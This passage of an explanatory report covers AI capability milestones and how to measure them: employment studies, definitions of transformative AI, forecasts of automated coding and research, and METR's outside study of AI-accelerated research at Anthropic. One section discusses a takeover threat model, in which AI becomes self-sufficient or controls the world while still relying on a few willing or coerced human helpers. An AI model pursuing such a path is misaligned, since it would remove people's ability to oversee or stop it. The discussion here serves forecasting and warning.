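The two studies measure different things. Dominski and Lee looked at whether AI could do the work, so their results may reflect other causes that affected the same occupations, such as cuts at technology firms after the pandemic hiring boom. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at workers and workplaces that had adopted AI, so their evidence about cause is stronger. However, Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones, and comparing workers who already have jobs could miss a fall in hiring.

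Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to robots than in other jobs. If AI in offices follows the same pattern, two years of data would be far too little to show it.

The data also lag behind the technology. In both studies of language models, the data end before any AI had completed 3% of the RLI's projects. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and no published employment study can yet include its effects.

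### Which tool to use

The choice depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Most suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Can AI do this task? | A milestone with its own test |
| How much human work does AI save? | Human hours per pencil, survey report or other fixed product |
| Which occupations should a retraining scheme watch? | Several recent exposure scores combined |
| Is AI replacing people now? | Employment and pay records for workers whose employers use AI, with a comparison group |
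| How many people will an occupation employ in ten years? | A job forecast that states its assumptions about cost, reliability, law, demand and reorganisation |

A capabilities timeline can rule out some job forecasts. If AI can't yet handle a customer who changes her mind halfway through a call, a forecast that it will run a call centre without people next year is wrong, whatever the software costs. A milestone that AI has met supports a much weaker conclusion about jobs, since employment of surveyors could rise or fall after AI learned to do 80% of their work.

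Employment is good evidence of capability only when it changes because of AI. If a firm hands a whole department's work to AI and keeps its customers for a year, AI can evidently do most of that work. If employment stays the same, the AI may be incapable, expensive, illegal to use or so helpful that demand has grown. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual computer-based tasks, and describes the newest models as close to meeting that definition. It also states that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. An AI could therefore meet every intellectual milestone on a timeline while most people were still employed.

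Some capabilities would matter even if they never affected employment. An AI that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not it puts security engineers out of work, and a government that watched only the labour market would have no warning of it.

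## Milestones close to transformative AI

If AI met every intellectual milestone while most people kept their jobs, it would count as transformative under some definitions but not others. People have defined transformative AI in at least four ways, none of which includes a test that anyone could run, so researchers have proposed other late milestones with more exact wording. Most concern AI research, because AI that can improve AI might make the remaining milestones arrive sooner.

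### Four definitions of the endpoint

| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | AI brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Tenfold growth | Software makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable |
| PASTA (Karnofsky's name) | AI can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology |
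| Half of all work | AI replaces people in at least 50% of economically useful work |

A commenter on Karnofsky's 2021 post argued that the first three are too vague to settle a forecast. By the commenter's figures, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, roughly the period of the Industrial Revolution, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If the standard is tripling in 80 years, ordinary software may already have met it.

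The tenfold version looks more exact. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and at 30% a year it would double in less than three. But growth usually has several causes, so people could agree on the figures and still disagree about whether AI was responsible. The definition also misses slow changes. The commenter imagined an economy that grows only 1% a year for 150 years, ending up about 4.4 times as large, while AI gradually changes society's governing values. Many people who worry about AI would call that result transformative.

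The definition of PASTA has no threshold for how much faster science must go. One commenter pointed out that scientists of the past might think today's computers had already automated most of their work, and that going from 90% to 99% automation could take years without any jump in growth.

Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" is vague and said he wouldn't give it to superforecasters as a question. He kept the term because he had seen no better way to point at something important. He also believed that enough automation would make science advance faster than ever before, though he didn't claim to have proved it. The commenter then asked why a concept unsuitable for clear forecasts could be used to forecast a year. That objection seems right, because a vague definition can show which direction to look in, but Karnofsky's 50% chance by 2060 requires an event that either happens or doesn't.

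The definition by share of work comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). It includes a number, but checking it would require a list of all economically useful work. The paper's survey instead asked AI researchers what share of paid tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers in 2018 were 21.5% at the time and 60% within ten years. Nobody had counted the tasks, so we can't check either figure.

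### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report that Karnofsky relied on and now works at METR, thinks exact definitions matter more as the event gets closer. If someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the wait. In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three levels of automation by asking what would happen if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared from a field:

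- *Adequacy:* without people, the machines still make some progress, however slowly.
- *Parity:* losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- *Supremacy:* progress would speed up if the people left.

No major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy. Farms would lose well over 90% of their output without machines, but all of it without people, since people still have to drive the tractors to plant and harvest. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because farming requires both people and machines.

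The figures below are invented, for an AI company that makes 100 units of progress a year with both its staff and its AI:

| Level reached | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. In the table, that would require at least 75 units without people, which is somewhat beyond parity. At supremacy, AI research would be like chess, where human help makes a computer play worse.

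She applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and other equipment that AI depends on, which makes six milestones. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives her date for research parity as early 2030, which would put supremacy around early 2031. The production milestones would come later, as AI learned to operate robots and factories built enough of them.

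Redwood Research's median estimate for parity in AI research is early 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028, though its measure of parity compares losing the staff with going back to the AI of 2020. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had recently doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from 15% to about 30%, partly because more useful AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

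The definitions are clear, but no company will fire its researchers to test whether AI meets them. Cotra admits that adequacy would be easy to miss, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. A company could run a smaller test by giving AI agents a copy of its code and a fixed amount of computing power, letting them work without human help for three months, and checking whether they had produced a better model than the one they started with.

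### AI that could survive without people

Cotra had already proposed a milestone that covers production as well as research. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she asks whether AI could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI would need to run power plants, repair machines, mine quartz, make chips and build more data centres. She thinks AI could reach this milestone within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036.

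She is interested in whether AI could take over the world. AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself, so it would have to become self-sufficient before causing that kind of catastrophe. But AI might control the world before then, while it still depended on people for physical work.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about four things:

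- *Hands.* Lee thinks robots are far from matching the touch and precision of human hands. Cotra leans toward thinking that the software controlling the robots is a bigger problem than their bodies.
- *Repairs.* A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't worth buying, however capable it is. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself.
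- *Unwritten knowledge.* If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error.
- *Scale.* Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

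The disagreement about scale depends on how many robots AI would need. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 5 million after about nine years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain a reasonably large AI population, and that number is just about reachable in her ten years if the doubling starts now. Lee doesn't think it has started, because today's robots aren't good enough to count.

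Lee also doubts that companies will want humanoid robots for most tasks. A cheaper machine bolted to the floor can do 95% to 99% of a job if a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to it. Automation could then spread for decades without making people unnecessary. He would take a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he is wrong. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years or if automation stopped spreading through the chip industry.

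Self-sufficiency is too late a milestone to give much warning, but Cotra suggests tracking progress toward it by how many humans the AI population needs to keep itself running. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. Measuring it would require a map of the whole supply chain, which nobody has made. The map would be worth making even if Lee is right, because a fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would mean that AI needed only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

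### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the automated coder, which applies Cotra's parity to programming alone and doesn't require robots. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave new forecasts in August, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can:

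| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They previously relied on METR's time horizon, but they couldn't tell what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

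Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. His overall median is earlier because he combines this method with others, including one based on AI companies' revenue.

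The starting point is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The same calculation with these figures gives a wide range of dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
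| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

A nearly fourfold disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore changes the date by only about two and a half years. The doubling time matters at least as much. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because other researchers he respects think progress is slower. If the doubling time were ten months, his 21 months would become 42.

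### From coding to research

An automated coder would not be enough to automate AI research, because someone would still have to decide what to code. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2025 workshop on the subject, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They rank research work on a ladder of four rungs: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Benchmarks existed for the first two rungs, but they knew of none for the top two. They suggest timing how long AI takes to climb each rung, although evidence about the top rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation.

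The participants also had different pictures of what happens as AI takes over more of the work:

| Model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster research helps to automate the remaining tasks, which makes research faster still |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but improvements get harder to find and capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some of the tasks, and these hold back everything else |
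| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

Amdahl's law comes from computing and has a simple formula:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work AI can't speed up + share it can speed up ÷ speed-up on that share)

If AI makes 90% of research work 100 times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 9 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100)). At 99%, it becomes about 50 times as fast. The step from 90% to 99%, which Karnofsky's commenter expected to go unnoticed, could therefore matter more than all the earlier automation. Whether people would notice it depends on how long it takes.

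### Rating sixty research tasks

Measuring what share of the work AI does requires a list of tasks. O\*NET, the American database of occupations, is too broad for this. The first task it lists for computer researchers is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, covers monitoring a training run and correcting it when something goes wrong.

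Each task gets a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result |
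| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are subjective, and the list describes how people do research today. AI might not need to write memos summarising results for colleagues, so a low rating on that task might not slow research. AI might also make progress through a process that looks nothing like the current one, which the list wouldn't cover.

Anthropic adopted the scale within three months. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level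 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These are the best figures any AI company has published on the question, but Anthropic's product, Claude, rated its own contribution. An outside team could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. The 26% also doesn't mean that people do 26% less work, because at level 4 a person still has to ask for the work and approve it, and the tasks that AI doesn't lead may take most of the researchers' time.

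OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI made the measurements itself, which makes the claim harder to assess, so a timeline should mark this milestone as claimed. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

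### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up an AI company's research. During an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, it interviewed staff and had access to information about training and computing power and to the results of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main finding was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

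Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's model development to AI, but considered that share very uncertain. People remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where people who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With an uplift of 12 times in October 2026, Kokotajlo's calculation would predict an automated coder by February 2027. But if researchers did 12 times as much useful work, one might expect the models to improve at more than 1.9 times the old rate.

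Amdahl's law is one way to reconcile the numbers. If AI made 52% of the research process 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other 48%, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the overall speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12), or about 1.9. Or people may be bad at guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. The figures also cover different periods, since the 12 is for a model from the autumn and the 1.9 is an average over a year. The effect of the newest model may not have shown up yet.

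METR's result also allows a rough check on parity. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, nearly 40% slower than it did. Losing the people who still direct the research would presumably have slowed it far more. The true slowdown from losing AI would be larger than this estimate, because Anthropic was already using some AI before October 2025. Even so, AI research at Anthropic does not appear to have reached parity by the autumn of 2026.

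The study has serious limits. Anthropic could censor non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported METR's conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than usual. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR estimated the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

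### What would change researchers' minds

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked what milestones would show that AI was about to accelerate its own development. Individual researchers suggested these milestones, so they don't represent a consensus. The second column gives a judgement of where each milestone stood in late 2026.

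| Suggested milestone | Status |
|---|---|
| AI reaches the top level in mathematics and coding contests | Met in mathematics in 2025 |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code | Probably met, where the code is easy to check |
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Unknown: METR's tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Claimed by Anthropic's staff; outside evidence is much lower |
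| AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost by itself | Unclear |
| AI invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model | Unclear |
| Companies keep their most advanced models for internal use | Partly met: METR studied three recent unreleased models at Anthropic |

Most of the milestones AI has met involve carrying out well-defined work. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished this from having good research ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder. Two thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. "AI invents a new training method" is therefore more informative for a timeline than another coding milestone. It would need a clear criterion for being met, such as that outside researchers can reproduce the method and that it cuts the cost of training by a stated amount.

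One interviewee, a forecaster, said that the more concretely any such threshold is worded, the less closely it matches the abstract danger that people worry about. Newman's tests for milestones have the same trade-off, and it is worse near the end of the timeline because nobody has seen what the milestone is supposed to indicate.

The public might also not see the result if companies use their models only internally. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, often to protect their lead over competitors. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that employees should find it fairly easy to judge whether AI has taken over their company's research, while the public may learn much later. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the gap between a company's best internal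 model and its best public one. They also consider laws that would require companies to report such indicators to governments, but warn that strict rules could discourage companies from sharing information informally.

More data may not settle whether AI progress will be fast or slow. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence for the other. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress can take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress can blame the software connecting the model to the computer. If AI automates more tasks each month, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were the easy ones.

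It helps to track both the share of research that AI leads and the pace at which AI improves. Under the explosion model, both should keep rising, and the pace should rise faster and faster. If the share grows but the pace levels off, a fizzle or Amdahl's law is more likely. Ratings that stay low on the same few tasks would point to Amdahl's law, while new human tasks that weren't on Epoch AI's original list would point to an expanding pie. Both measures rose at Anthropic in 2026, which fits both the early stages of an explosion and a bottleneck that the company hasn't reached yet.

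### Whether any capability marks the change

In their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no capability threshold marks the moment when AI transforms the world. They say the effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, which takes decades. On this view, an AI system could pass the last test on a timeline without immediately changing most people's lives.

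Narayanan explains part of the reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk. AI has to learn to handle unusual cases, and much of that learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Even with faster computers, companies would still have to wait for the experience to accumulate, and customers might still not want to test a system while it makes its mistakes.

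The slow replacement of radiologists fits this argument well, but AI companies would probably adopt AI faster. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that once AI has the necessary abilities, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. The industry has few rules about how it does its research, its staff like new technology, and its leaders are already trying to automate as much of their own work as they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could try to take over that part of the business. Toner and colleagues add that the people who build a model know its weaknesses and can train it on exactly the tasks they need.

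Anthropic's figures support Cotra on this point. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too fast to fit a pattern of diffusion over decades, even if the ratings are generous. But it happened in an office, where most mistakes do little harm and people can test the results quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept these figures and still expect hospitals, building sites and chip factories to change slowly.

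The disagreement is then about whether AI that can do AI research could quickly learn other work. Toner and colleagues identify two relevant factors. One is sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. The other is how far a field depends on sequential real-world experiments, which limit the pace however clever the researcher is. If automated research produced AI that learned a new trade from a few examples, most of Narayanan's delay would disappear. But if every trade still required years of data from real workplaces, AI companies could automate themselves and leave the rest of the economy much as it was.

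Chip factories would be a good test case because they belong to the AI supply chain but do physical work where mistakes are expensive. An observer could record when AI and robots first pass an independent test of maintaining an unfamiliar production line, then count the human hours per chip each year. Under Cotra's argument, those hours should fall steeply within about two years of the pass, while under Kapoor and Narayanan's, most of them would remain at that point and the fall would take decades. Hospitals could serve as a comparison. If human hours fell quickly in chip factories but not in hospitals, Cotra would be right about the AI industry, and Kapoor and Narayanan would be right about at least one large part of the economy outside it.
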